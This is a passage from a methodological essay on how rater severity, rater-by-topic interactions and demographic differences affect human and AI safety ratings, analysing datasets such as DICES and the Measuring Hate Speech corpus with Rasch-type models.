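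The two raters differ in severity by 2.49 logits. If the more lenient rater has a 20% chance of answering yes to a yes-or-no question about a reply, that rater's odds of answering yes are 0.25 to 1. Adding 2.49 logits multiplies those odds by 12.1, to 3 to 1, so the more severe rater has a 75% chance of answering yes.

The gap is wider still with the three answers in DICES, because Niu and colleagues' equation applies the difference in severity twice, once from "No" to "Unsure" and again from "Unsure" to "Yes". The odds of "Yes" against "No" differ by a factor of 12.1 × 12.1, or about 145. If we leave out "Unsure" as an approximation, since it was never the most likely answer, a 20% chance of "Yes" becomes about 97%. Anyone could check this by counting each rater's "Yes" answers in the public data.

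Five raters are too few to show how much DICES raters in general differ in severity. If severity follows a bell curve, five people will span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so the range of these five suggests a standard deviation of about 1.1 logits. But the range varies a lot between samples this small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 logits.

The sample may also include people whose work the DICES team rejected. Niu and colleagues describe a dataset of 123 raters, the number before the team removed 19 for poor work, and do not mention excluding those 19. If they drew from all 123, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the five was among the 19. One reason for removal was giving every conversation the same label, and the most lenient rater came close to doing that. All five raters fitted the model acceptably, but this does not rule out poor work, because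 the model can easily predict a person who almost always answers "No". The paper also contains text left over from earlier examples, including a comment on a nine-point scale that DICES does not use. A new analysis of all 104 accepted raters would be much stronger evidence.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe the Measuring Hate Speech corpus in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each comment that targeted an identity group, such as a race or religion, raters answered ten questions. These ranged from the comment's general sentiment to whether it called for genocide, and included a direct question about whether it was hate speech.

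Each rater received 26 comments. Six came from a reference set that the team had chosen to illustrate the levels of the scale, and each reference comment collected between 500 and 1,200 ratings. The other 20 came in groups of four. Each group went to four raters and included comments from across the expected range, so nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments. Before relying on the severity estimates, the team checked how raters and comments were linked and found that they formed a single network, with no two points more than six steps apart.

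Kennedy and colleagues plot rater severity in a histogram and give no standard deviation, but they report a separation reliability of 0.94 for raters. That corresponds to a separation of √(0.94/0.06), or about 4, so the true standard deviation of severity is about four times the typical standard error. A careful rater gave roughly 200 answers, which makes a standard error of 0.15 to 0.20 logits plausible. The standard deviation would then be about 0.6 to 0.8 logits.

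The reliability of 0.94 is probably too high because it is calculated as if a rater's ten answers about one comment were separate pieces of evidence, although a bad first impression can affect all ten. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a model that groups these answers would give a more accurate figure. Raters also typically finished their 26 comments in one sitting, with a median time of 49 minutes, so the reliability reflects how well the data separate raters over that sitting. A rater might have been harsher or more lenient on another day.

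### Raters removed before scoring

The final scores in the hate-speech corpus come from about two thirds of the raters who took part. Kennedy and colleagues first removed raters with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37 and those who reported that fewer than 20% of their comments targeted an identity group. In every batch of 26 comments, at least 6 (23%) targeted an identity group, and the team expected about 71% to do so.

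The distribution of raters by the share of comments they marked as targeting a group had two peaks, at 73% and 4%. The 4% peak probably consists largely of people hurrying through the task, since raters who answered that a comment targeted no group could skip most of the questions about it for the same pay.

These two rules removed 24% of the raters and left 8,472. The team then excluded people who skipped too many questions about themselves, finished too quickly, seemed to be outside the United States or had an extreme severity, which left 7,619. The published counts differ, however, because *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments as the totals after all the exclusions.

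Removing raters with extreme severities narrows the spread among those who remain. A rater can be extreme and still be consistent, so this rule excludes some people for being unusually strict or lenient and others for careless work. A safety team that hires from the same crowd without such filters should expect differences in severity larger than 0.6 to 0.8 logits.

### Severity compared with the differences between outputs

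The table compares the spread of raters' severity with the spread of the things they rated. The figures are rough conversions from published results. Logits from separate analyses are not exactly the same unit, so the figures are best compared within each column.

| Standard deviation, in logits | DICES sample | Hate-speech corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of individual raters | About 1.1 | About 0.6 to 0.8 |
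| Average severity of a random panel | About 0.5 (five raters) | About 0.3 to 0.4 (four raters) |
| Harmfulness of the things rated | About 0.3 | About 2.1 |

The 0.3 figure comes from the range of Niu and colleagues' estimates for the 100 conversations, −0.72 to 0.99. The 2.1 figure is the typical error Kennedy and colleagues found when they predicted the average score for every comment.

In the hate-speech corpus, the variance in severity between panels of four raters is only about 2% to 4% of the variance between comments. Correcting for severity would move a typical comment by about a third of a logit on a scale from −8 to +5. The correction is worth making, but it would change the position of most comments very little.

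In the DICES sample, by contrast, if each conversation had gone to a different panel of five, chance differences in the panels' severity would have been larger than the differences between the conversations. The figure of 0.3 for the differences between conversations may be too low, because Niu and colleagues' estimation method can pull the conversations' values towards the average. But even if the true figure were twice as large, severity would still add a great deal of noise to ratings from separate panels, a problem that DICES avoids through its crossed design.

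The contrast comes largely from the material being rated. Kennedy and colleagues deliberately sampled comments across the whole range from support for a group to calls to kill its members. The DICES conversations all involve people trying to provoke a chatbot, and most of the replies cover a much narrower range. Comparing two versions of a well-trained model is closer to the DICES case.

The choice of question can affect ratings more than the choice of rater. In the hate-speech corpus, criterion difficulty ranged from −2.62 logits for negative sentiment to 3.11 for genocide. That 5.7-logit range is more than twice the gap between the most severe and most lenient of the five DICES raters. In the DICES sample, the criteria spanned 2.4 logits, about as much as the raters.

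Kennedy and colleagues used their adjusted scores to train language models to rate new comments. They gave some of these models each rater's severity along with the text, so that the models could learn how a lenient or severe person would answer. The best predictions correlated at 0.84 with the adjusted scores, compared with 0.66 for the toxicity score from Google's Perspective, a widely used moderation tool. This comparison favours the new models because Google did not design Perspective to predict this scale. It also does not show how much of the gain came from adjusting for severity.

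### A ranking that changed after adjustment

Correcting for severity matters to a developer in practice if it changes which model comes out ahead. It did in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's reanalysis of news summaries, where severe raters are those who give low marks. However, their data concern quality and do not show how raters differ on harm.

The 15 raters scored summaries of 639 articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7, which produced 6,312 sets of scores. Agreement was modest on the 371 summaries that at least two raters scored, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for accuracy. Three raters tended to be severe and three others consistently lenient. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

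Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ranked the sources in three ways. The leading trained models were T5, a supervised model trained on human-written news summaries, and two models trained on human feedback.

| Scores used | Order of the leading trained models |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | T5, supervised model, larger feedback model |
| Rasch-type model without rater terms | T5, larger feedback model, supervised model |
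| Many-facet model | The two feedback models, then T5 and the supervised model |

The larger feedback model overtook the supervised one before the analysis corrected for differences between raters, so at least part of the change in ranking comes from the change of scale. Converting marks to logits stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 6.5 to 6.9 counts for more than a rise from 4.5 to 4.9. Because most raters gave many sevens, a source with many near-perfect summaries and a few poor ones can overtake a consistently good source, even if every rater is equally severe.

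The second change, which ranked both feedback models highest, appeared only when the statistical model included raters. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted that model separately for each source, so each fit has its own zero point. They do not state how they set these zero points.

Suppose two sources have the same true quality of 1 logit. On average, the first source's raters are half a logit more severe than the full group of raters, and the second's are half a logit more lenient. If each source is fitted separately and each fit sets its own raters' average severity to zero, as is usual, the first source gets an estimated quality of 0.5 logits and the second gets 1.5. The adjustment corrects for differences among the raters of each source, but it leaves in place the whole difference between the two groups of raters, which must be removed to compare the sources.

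In these data, the zero points of the separate fits may nearly match, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on and the sources therefore had similar groups of raters. But then severity should also nearly cancel out of the raw averages, and correcting for it should hardly change the order. If the groups did differ enough for severity to distort the raw ranking, the separate fits would be hard to compare. In both cases, it is hard to credit the new order to a successful correction for severity.

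Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the rise of the larger feedback model to raters who scored it severely and kept to the middle of the scale. Keeping to the middle could have affected the result, because the adjustment gives each rater their own thresholds. But the estimates are based on little data. Each rater scored an average of about 22 summaries from each source, which leaves about 88 scores for estimating a severity and six thresholds. Few of those scores were at the low end of the scale.

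Fitting all the sources together, without a separate effect for each, would put them on one scale. Resampling the articles would show whether the leading models are far enough apart to rank. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. It shows that a ranking can depend on the scoring method, but not which ranking is right.

### AI raters on the human scale

The hate-speech corpus also provides a scale for measuring the severity of AI raters. Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine language models 70 of its reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, and asked the same ten questions. They fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from human ratings, and used the models' answers to estimate only each model's severity and the response thresholds. This gave all nine models the same human reference point, which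 the separate fits of the summary data lacked.

All nine models were more severe than the median human rater. The table lists their severities with the published signs reversed. The last column assumes a yes-or-no question to which a human rater whose severity is zero, normally the average, has a 20% chance of saying yes.

| Model | Severity, in logits | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 23% |
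| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 24% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.40 | 27% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.43 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.54 | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.71 | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.76 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.27 | 47% |

The standard deviation of severity across the nine models is 0.33 logits, about half the rough figure for human raters in the same corpus. But the models' average severity is 0.56 logits above zero. Averaging the ratings of several models would reduce the effect of differences between them while leaving most of this shared shift. Measuring the shift would require human ratings of a few dozen of the same outputs.

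The human reference point has weaknesses too. The comments date from 2019 and the original analysis of the ratings from 2020, and people's standards may have changed since. Sachdeva and Boudol also say they fitted the human scale to the full corpus, which may have included the people whom Kennedy and colleagues had removed for hurrying. Some of those people may have answered "no" to save time. If so, the human median would be too lenient and the models would look more severe than they are.

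More capable models tended to be less severe and so closer to the human average. Across 33 models, the published severity scores, on which higher values mean less severe, had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability. Many of these models came from the same few companies, though, so they are not independent evidence. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest several possible causes, including changes in training and better judgment of nuance, but their data cannot separate them.

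An AI rater's severity also depends on the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, putting genocide first and sentiment last, most models flagged less readily, and the change was statistically significant for four of the nine. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84, or 0.61 logits, which is more than half the distance between the most and least severe models in the table.

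Asking the questions one at a time had a smaller effect on most models. Six moved by 0.18 logits or less, but MiniMax M2.5 became 0.63 logits more severe, which moved it from third-lowest in the table to near the top. A severity estimate for an AI rater therefore applies to one model with one prompt, and a developer who changes either should measure severity again. Sachdeva and Boudol collected only one answer per model for each comment and question order, so they could not measure how much severity varies between runs of the same prompt.

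### Severity from one question to the next

Using one severity value per rater assumes that each rater is equally strict on every question. In the DICES sample, agreement among raters varied so much between questions that one value per rater is unlikely to be enough. The intraclass correlation was 0.62 for political affiliation but 0.03 for breaches of policy. On the policy question, two raters had a correlation of −0.17, so one was slightly more likely to say yes when the other said no. Individual correlations are imprecise because there were 100 conversations and some questions had few "Yes" answers, but the contrast between the two questions is large.

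Differences in overall severity do not explain the weak agreement. Averaged over the six questions, the correlation between pairs of raters ranged from 0.23 to 0.37. It was highest for the most severe and most lenient raters, who agreed slightly more than other pairs about which conversations were worse even though they differed most in how much they flagged.

Niu and colleagues conclude, from weak evidence, that the six questions do not measure a single kind of harm. If that is correct, a rater's one severity value is an average over several standards, and two raters with the same value could be strict about different things.

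Sachdeva and Boudol tested the assumption that an AI rater is equally severe on every question. For each combination of the nine models and ten questions, they added a term for how far the model's severity on that question departs from its usual level. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant. Sachdeva and Boudol do not state the significance cut-off, but chance alone would produce about nine significant terms at the 10% level and four or five at the 5% level. A joint test of all 90 terms also gave very strong evidence that severity varied by question.

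All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the direct question about hate speech than expected from their overall severity. They were generally less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of human raters called it dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. Another comment described violence against disabled people. Nearly all the models and most of the humans agreed that it was violent, but 75% of the humans called it genocidal, compared with only one model.

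Sachdeva and Boudol infer from such cases that the models interpret the extreme questions more literally than people do, but apply the term "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a mention of an identity group. They suspect that safety training causes this broad use of the term, but did not test this.

High agreement among the models can hide their disagreement with human raters. On the hate-speech question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 among the nine models and 0.66 among human raters, but the models' average agreement with the median human answer was 0.70 on weighted kappa, the lowest of the ten questions. Subtracting each model's overall severity would not fix this, because it would still leave too many flags on the hate-speech question and would leave too few on the question about genocide.

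## When a rater's severity depends on the content

Suppose Eva and Finn rate the same 200 outputs, half about medicine and half about politics. Eva flags 40% of the medical outputs and 20% of the political ones, and Finn's rates are the reverse. Both flag 30% overall, so subtracting each rater's average severity leaves the gap between them on each topic unchanged.

The difference between Eva and Finn can still make one AI model look worse than another. Suppose the team next gives Eva the medical outputs of model A and Finn those of model B, and the two models are equally harmful. Eva will flag about 40% of A's outputs, and Finn will flag about 20% of B's. Correcting for overall severity does not reduce this gap. Checking for links between raters does not reveal the problem either, because Eva and Finn have already rated 200 of the same outputs.

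### The interaction term

To capture this pattern, analysts add an interaction term, β, to the Rasch equation:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ + s − δ − τ_k + β

Here β is how far a rater's severity on a given topic departs from their usual severity. If all 200 outputs are equally harmful, Eva's β is about +0.49 logits for medicine and −0.49 for politics, and Finn's values are the reverse.

As with severity and harmfulness, the ratings alone do not fix the zero point of β. A constant can move between Eva's β values and her severity, or between every rater's β for politics and the harmfulness of all political outputs, without changing the predicted ratings. The β values therefore have to be constrained to average zero for each rater and each topic. As a result, an interaction analysis cannot reveal a topic on which all raters are too strict, because the outputs on that topic would look more harmful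 instead.

The essay data in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* illustrate this limit. Women's essays scored 0.66 logits higher than men's. The women may have written better, or all the raters may have favoured women. Only outside evidence about how well women and men write can distinguish these explanations.

An interaction can involve other pairs besides rater and topic:

| Interaction | Example | What makes it hard to estimate |
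|---|---|---|
| Rater by output | A rater flags one evasive reply that similar raters pass | A single rating cannot separate it from error |
| Rater by criterion | A rater is strict about misinformation and lenient about insults | Rare harms produce few "Yes" answers |
| Rater by score category | A rater often moves from "No" to "Unsure" but seldom on to "Yes" | Each rater must use every category often enough |
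| Group by topic | Black raters flag more comments aimed at Black people than White raters do | Each group needs many raters, not just many ratings |

Differences in a rater's severity across score categories matter most when a decision depends on one boundary. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rater could be lenient when choosing between 0 and 1 and severe when choosing between 2 and 3. Their average severity might be zero, but they would still give too many outputs a score at or above a removal threshold of 3. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a 2026 conference paper on essay marking, found that such differences changed pass–fail decisions. Leaving them out of the model also biased the estimates of raters' overall severity.

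### Testing a single rater

When a rater is more severe on some parts of the material than on others, testing specialists call it *differential rater functioning*. Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation* describes a two-step test. The program first estimates harmfulness, severity and difficulty without any interactions and holds those values fixed. It then compares the number of flags the rater gave on each topic with the number expected from those values.

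For Eva's 100 medical outputs, the basic model predicts 30 flags, and she gave 40. The sum of p(1 − p) is 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21, so her estimated β is 10/21 = 0.48 logits, with a standard error of 1/√21 = 0.22. Their ratio, t, is 2.2, just above the usual cut-off of 2. If she had flagged 20 of 50 medical outputs, the estimate would be the same but t would be only 1.5. So even when a rater flags one topic twice as often as another, the test needs close to 100 outputs per topic to have a fair chance of detecting the difference.

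An analyst can test one suspected interaction, such as harsher ratings for essays by men, or search every combination for large departures. A search will find some by chance, since about 5% of t values fall beyond ±2 even when no interaction exists. In the Council of Europe's essay data, 10 of 54 combinations of rater and criterion (19%) had t values beyond ±2, compared with 24 of 611 combinations of rater and writer (4%). Eckes reported a similar pattern in 2005 for the writing and speaking sections of the same German test, where raters were much less consistent across criteria than across test-takers.

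Sample size partly explains this contrast. Each rater used each criterion about 36 times but gave each writer only three scores, one per criterion. A test based on three scores will miss most real interactions and can also produce huge estimates. One rater's scores for one writer were almost three points higher in total than the model predicted, which gave an interaction of 3.57 logits. The standard error was 1.16, so t was 3.1, but with so few scores the p-value was still 0.09.

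### Shrinking noisy estimates

Because each estimate contains chance error, the estimates for a group of raters vary more than the raters' true departures do. In Winsteps' example, the estimated interactions have a standard deviation of 0.47 logits and a typical standard error of 0.32, so the true standard deviation is about √(0.47² − 0.32²) = 0.34. Only roughly 54% of the variance in the estimates, (0.47² − 0.32²)/0.47², reflects true differences. According to Winsteps, extreme scores inflated even this figure.

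A multilevel model uses the same reasoning to correct each estimate. It treats raters' departures as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, estimates the width of the curve from all the ratings, and multiplies each rater's estimate by:

true variance / (true variance + squared standard error)

With a true standard deviation of 0.34, Eva's estimate of 0.48 shrinks to 0.34 when it comes from 100 medical outputs. If it came from only ten, it would shrink to 0.10.

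Shrinkage reduces the average error across raters, but it also makes unusual raters look ordinary when they have rated few outputs. A rater who recognizes a medical danger that others miss would get an estimate close to zero after rating ten outputs. Pooling raters who share a background can provide more evidence, if that background affects how they rate.

### Hate speech and its targets

The clearest evidence of an interaction between group and topic comes from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses this corpus to test whether raters are more severe on comments that target their own group.

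Each rater received two severity estimates, one from comments aimed at Black people and one from comments aimed at White people. The median Black rater was 0.35 logits more severe on comments aimed at Black people than on those aimed at White people, which multiplies the odds of a more hateful answer by 1.42. For the median White rater, the difference was −0.03 logits, which is close to zero. Individual raters in both groups varied widely.

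Much of that variation must be noise, because the 4,276 raters in this comparison saw, on average, fewer than two comments about White people. When Sachdeva and colleagues instead fitted an interaction term for each rater, most of the terms were not statistically significant.

They then pooled raters into eight racial groups and estimated a term for each combination of the rater's group and the comment's target. Adding these 64 terms clearly improved the fit (p = 0.00000008). Most groups rated comments about their own group more severely. The evidence for this was strong for White raters (p = 0.0001) and Black raters (p = 0.0007), but weaker for Asian and Middle Eastern raters (both p about 0.02) because there were eight such tests. Latinx raters showed no significant effect despite a large sample.

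An agreement coefficient would not have revealed this pattern, because Krippendorff's alpha was about the same among Black raters as among White raters. Members of a group can agree with one another just as much whether the group as a whole is strict or lenient.

The difference also depended on what raters were asked. Black raters found one comment, a profane insult to a Black woman, more disrespectful, humiliating and hateful than White raters did, but the two groups agreed about how violent it was.

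### Race and topic in DICES

In DICES-350, the 21 Asian raters called 39.1% of conversations unsafe, the 25 White raters 28.7%, and the 58 other raters 33.9%.

A multilevel regression of these verdicts estimates each rater's severity and each conversation's harmfulness, with extra terms for race, gender and topic. The table lists its main results for race. The extra terms show how the gap between a group and Asian raters changes on a particular topic.

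| Term | Estimate, in logits | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| White raters compared with Asian raters | −1.05 | 0.025 |
| Other raters compared with Asian raters | −0.73 | 0.059 |
| Other raters, extra term for miscellaneous topics | +0.57 | 0.013 |
| White raters, extra term for health | +0.68 | 0.076 |
| Other raters, extra term for politics | +0.47 | 0.062 |

Only two of the five results are statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level. The first two rows describe conversations about gender and sexuality, which are the regression's reference topic. For conversations about health, the estimated gap between White and Asian raters is −1.05 + 0.68 = −0.37 logits, so White raters were still less likely to flag them, but by a smaller margin.

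With seven topics and three racial groups, the regression has 12 extra terms of this kind. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, so the one significant topic term is weak evidence.

The p-values are probably too low as well. The regression gives each rater one severity for all topics, so if one White rater is unusually strict about health, the regression counts each of that person's health ratings as separate evidence about White raters.

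The regression also seems to have used only part of the data. AIC and BIC, two common measures of fit, differ by k × (ln n − 2) for a model with k parameters fitted to n ratings. Here they differ by 216.3 and the equation has 30 parameters, which implies about 10,000 ratings, not 36,400.

A related simulation drew teams of three to ten DICES raters in 12 combinations of size and racial mix. Average "reliability" rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 70.3% for teams of ten, which led to a recommendation of at least eight to ten diverse raters. But these percentages are rates of agreement between pairs of raters, not reliability coefficients. If raters flag a third of conversations, two will agree by chance about 56% of the time, so 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33.

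Adding people to a randomly drawn team should not change how often two members agree on average, so it is unclear why agreement rose. Team size and diversity increased together, so the rise cannot be attributed to diversity. A generalizability or dependability coefficient for the team's average score would be a better basis for choosing team size.

### Combinations of traits

In 2023, Homan and colleagues fitted larger multilevel models to DICES, combining the 350 conversations with the 990 that raters in the United States and India had judged. This gave them 252 raters in total. Their models allowed the effect of race to vary with gender, age and education.

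Race alone made no clear difference for the main groups, but combinations of race and gender did. East Asian women were estimated to be 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women more likely than White raters to do so. A single "Asian" category may hide this difference.

The study also tested whether some groups of raters responded more strongly than others to more harmful content. For Indigenous women, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme. For White women, it rose by only 11 percentage points. The dataset included only ten Indigenous raters, and the model gave a 99% probability that Indigenous raters responded more strongly than White raters but only a 23% probability that the difference was large.

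Some other findings are less certain. Indigenous raters without a college education appeared 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, or no difference. The results for age are unusable as published because the paper contradicts itself, reporting in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

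The interaction between rater group and content can be large for one output even when the groups differ little on average. For example, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters rated a chatbot's reply about the lynching tree "unsafe". Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than in most conversations.

### Different questions and reference standards

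When people rate images, group differences also depend on the wording of the question. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) had 630 people rate about 1,000 AI-generated images, with an average of 32 people per image. The raters were balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. They scored each image from 0 to 4, first for how harmful they found it themselves and then for how harmful they thought others would find it.

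| Average score | Men | Women | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the rater | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Harm to others | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

When raters are asked to predict how others will react instead of whether they are personally offended, the gap between women and men falls from 0.23 to 0.09, and the gap between Black and White raters falls from 0.43 to 0.20. Group and criterion interact, so a developer who asks only about personal offence will find larger group differences.

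The groups' scores overlap heavily on both questions. On personal harm, the probability that a randomly chosen score from a Black rater exceeded one from a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

Rastogi and colleagues also found that the diverse raters disagreed with trained safety experts more about biased images than about violent or sexual ones. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a later paper on these image ratings, simulated pairs of panels by repeatedly drawing five raters from one demographic group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 biased images that the other panels passed. Those were under 3% of all the images but a larger share of the biased ones.

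Groups can also differ in how well their scores track the degree of harm, whatever their average severity. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* measures whether images are more likely to be unsafe, according to a reference standard, with each step up a group's scale. It also measures whether unsafe images get higher scores than safe ones. A group that uses only 0 and 4 could separate safe from unsafe images well, but its scores would give little information about degrees of harm.

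The results depended on whose ratings served as the reference. Measured against experts who followed written guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst at giving higher scores to more harmful images, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. Measured against the rest of the crowd, Black groups did worst at both tasks. Their poor results could mean that Black raters saw harms that most of the crowd missed, so the paper warns against using these measures to exclude a group. Whether such differences count as error depends on what the ratings are meant to measure.

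### How much do personal traits explain?

Differences between groups are often statistically clear but small compared with differences between individuals. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fitted multilevel models to several safety datasets. Adding demographic traits improved the fit in all but two, yet reduced the variance between raters by only 5.25% on average. If the standard deviation of severity were 1 logit across all raters, a reduction of that size would leave a standard deviation of 0.97 logits among raters with the same traits.

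Personal traits alone also explained little of the variance in the PluriHarms ratings of 150 prompts, about 2%. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race did not predict the average score, but race, sexual orientation and political affiliation all affected how much weight people gave to harm to children. These interactions between trait and prompt were statistically significant but very small.

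Raters who differ by a fixed amount in severity disagree most about borderline outputs, so disagreement would peak near the middle of the harm scale even without an interaction between rater and content. The observed peak at middling to high harm (0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) is therefore not enough to show that severity depends on content. An interaction exists only if the stricter of two raters on one set of prompts is the more lenient on another.

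A person's earlier ratings predict their other ratings better than their traits do. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict ratings of the other 50. Its average error in predicting individual people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.254 when it was given averages across all raters to 0.196 when it was given each person's own ratings. Part of this gain may come from learning that someone is generally severe or avoids the ends of the scale, which the comparison does not separate from reactions to particular kinds of harm.

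### Correcting for the topic

The most direct correction is to give each rater a separate severity for each topic. When an element behaves differently in two parts of the data, Winsteps recommends splitting it into two elements. Eva would count as two raters, one for medicine and one for politics. After the adjustment, models A and B would both have a flag rate of about 30% on medical outputs.

However, splitting every rater by topic removes the links between topics. An analyst could still compare A with B on medicine, but could not tell whether medical or political outputs were more harmful without assuming that raters were equally severe on both. The method also needs many ratings per person, such as 700 to cover seven topics at 100 outputs each. With fewer ratings, it is safer to use a multilevel model, although it will only partly correct for each rater's severity.

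The topics may be badly chosen. A rater who seems strict about "health" might be reacting only to advice about drugs. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues treat each text as having several hidden traits instead of one level of harm, so raters can differ in ways that do not match predefined topics. Such models are more flexible but harder to interpret, because someone has to work out what each trait means.

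Reporting each topic separately requires no estimate of β. If the same raters judge both models' medical outputs, a rater who is strict on medicine is strict on both models, so the comparison stays fair. Each model's medical flag rate is less certain. Suppose raters' departures on medicine have a standard deviation of 0.34 logits, or about 7 percentage points when they flag 30% of outputs. This adds a standard error of about 3 points to the medical flag rate with five raters, and 1.3 points with 30. Rating more medical outputs would not reduce it.

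A report that gives a single overall score needs to state the mix of topics behind it. If one model's test set is half medical and another's is a tenth medical, their overall flag rates can differ even if the models behave identically. The developer can calculate a flag rate for each topic and then average those rates using the same topic weights for both models.

Developers also need to choose the mix of raters deliberately. For the lynching-tree reply, a panel with equal numbers of Black and White raters would have an expected flag rate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 36% = 53%. If a tenth of the panel were Black, the rate would be 39%, and a large panel's majority vote would change from "unsafe" to "safe". A developer can recruit raters to match a chosen population or weight each group's ratings afterwards. Weighting is cheaper, but when a group has few raters, the result depends heavily on those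 few people.

Matching a panel on demographics does not make up for having few raters, since people with the same traits still differ widely. Homan and colleagues recommend having more people rate each output, even if each person then rates fewer outputs. This improves the average across raters but leaves less evidence about how any one rater responds to each topic. A team that wants to correct for individual raters therefore needs each person to rate more outputs, even if fewer people rate each one.

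Sachdeva and colleagues advise against sending comments about a minority to raters from that minority, even though those raters notice more. The researchers would rather intervene with majority-group raters, who lack the minority's lived experience, to make them as sensitive to such comments as minority raters are.

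## What true harmfulness can mean

Training majority-group raters to be as sensitive as minority raters makes sense only if the minority's severity is closer to the truth. Likewise, any adjustment for severity moves scores towards some standard, which improves them only if that standard is right. "True harmfulness" could mean at least four things.

| "True harmfulness" means | A rater's severity is then | What adjusting for severity achieves |
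|---|---|---|
| The average judgment of a chosen population | That person's distance from the average | Removes the luck of which panel member judged which output |
| A position on a fitted scale | A value the model needs in order to place the outputs | Forms part of the definition |
| Conformity to a written policy, as experts apply it | A misapplication of the policy | Makes raters alike, but not necessarily right |
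| The damage the output would do | A bias in forecasting, or a view about acceptable risk | Makes forecasts comparable, but not accurate |

If true harmfulness means the average judgment of all adults in the United States, each person's severity is part of what is being measured. Severity distorts the result only when a panel includes too many or too few strict people. Adjusting for severity cannot correct this, because it compares raters only with one another. If a panel of five is on average half a logit more severe than the public, adjustment removes the differences among the five but leaves the half-logit error in every score. A larger random sample of raters would shrink that error.

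A fitted scale starts from a theory of what is being measured. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) sets out eight levels, from supportive speech at −2 to calls for genocide at 5, and covers them with ten questions. But the resulting scale also depends on who answers the questions, so a comment's position on it has meaning only in relation to a particular set of raters. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a second scale using only the answers of nine language models on 5,990 comments. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale than on the first.

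A written policy and a population can also disagree. *Whose View of Safety?* reports that raters trained in a safety policy called 24% of 1,000 AI-generated images unsafe by majority vote. They passed many images that a demographically diverse crowd found biased, but fewer of those it found violent or sexual. The team had favoured images on which earlier judges were split, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary images. The ratings can measure this gap, but they cannot show whether the crowd is too severe about bias or the policy raters are too lenient. That depends on whether the policy or the crowd defines harm.

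Many people call an output harmful to mean that it would do damage, but raters can only forecast that damage. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated AI responses to people in distress. One said a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said the same response could suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater has to imagine who is reading it.

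### The zero-point problem

Suppose every rater is one logit too lenient by whatever standard is correct. Then 50%, 73% and 88% of raters should flag outputs with a true harmfulness of 0, 1 and 2 logits, but only 27%, 50% and 73% do. The analysis sets the raters' average severity to zero, as usual, so it places the outputs at −1, 0 and 1.

The order and spacing of the outputs are right, but every output looks less harmful than it is. No check on the ratings can reveal this. The raters fit the model, and the scores can be highly reliable. Generalizability theory cannot detect the error either, because leniency that all raters share is not a difference between them. Adding more raters from the same pool would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong level. As Kennedy and colleagues point out, ratings can be reliable because several people agree on a biased assessment.

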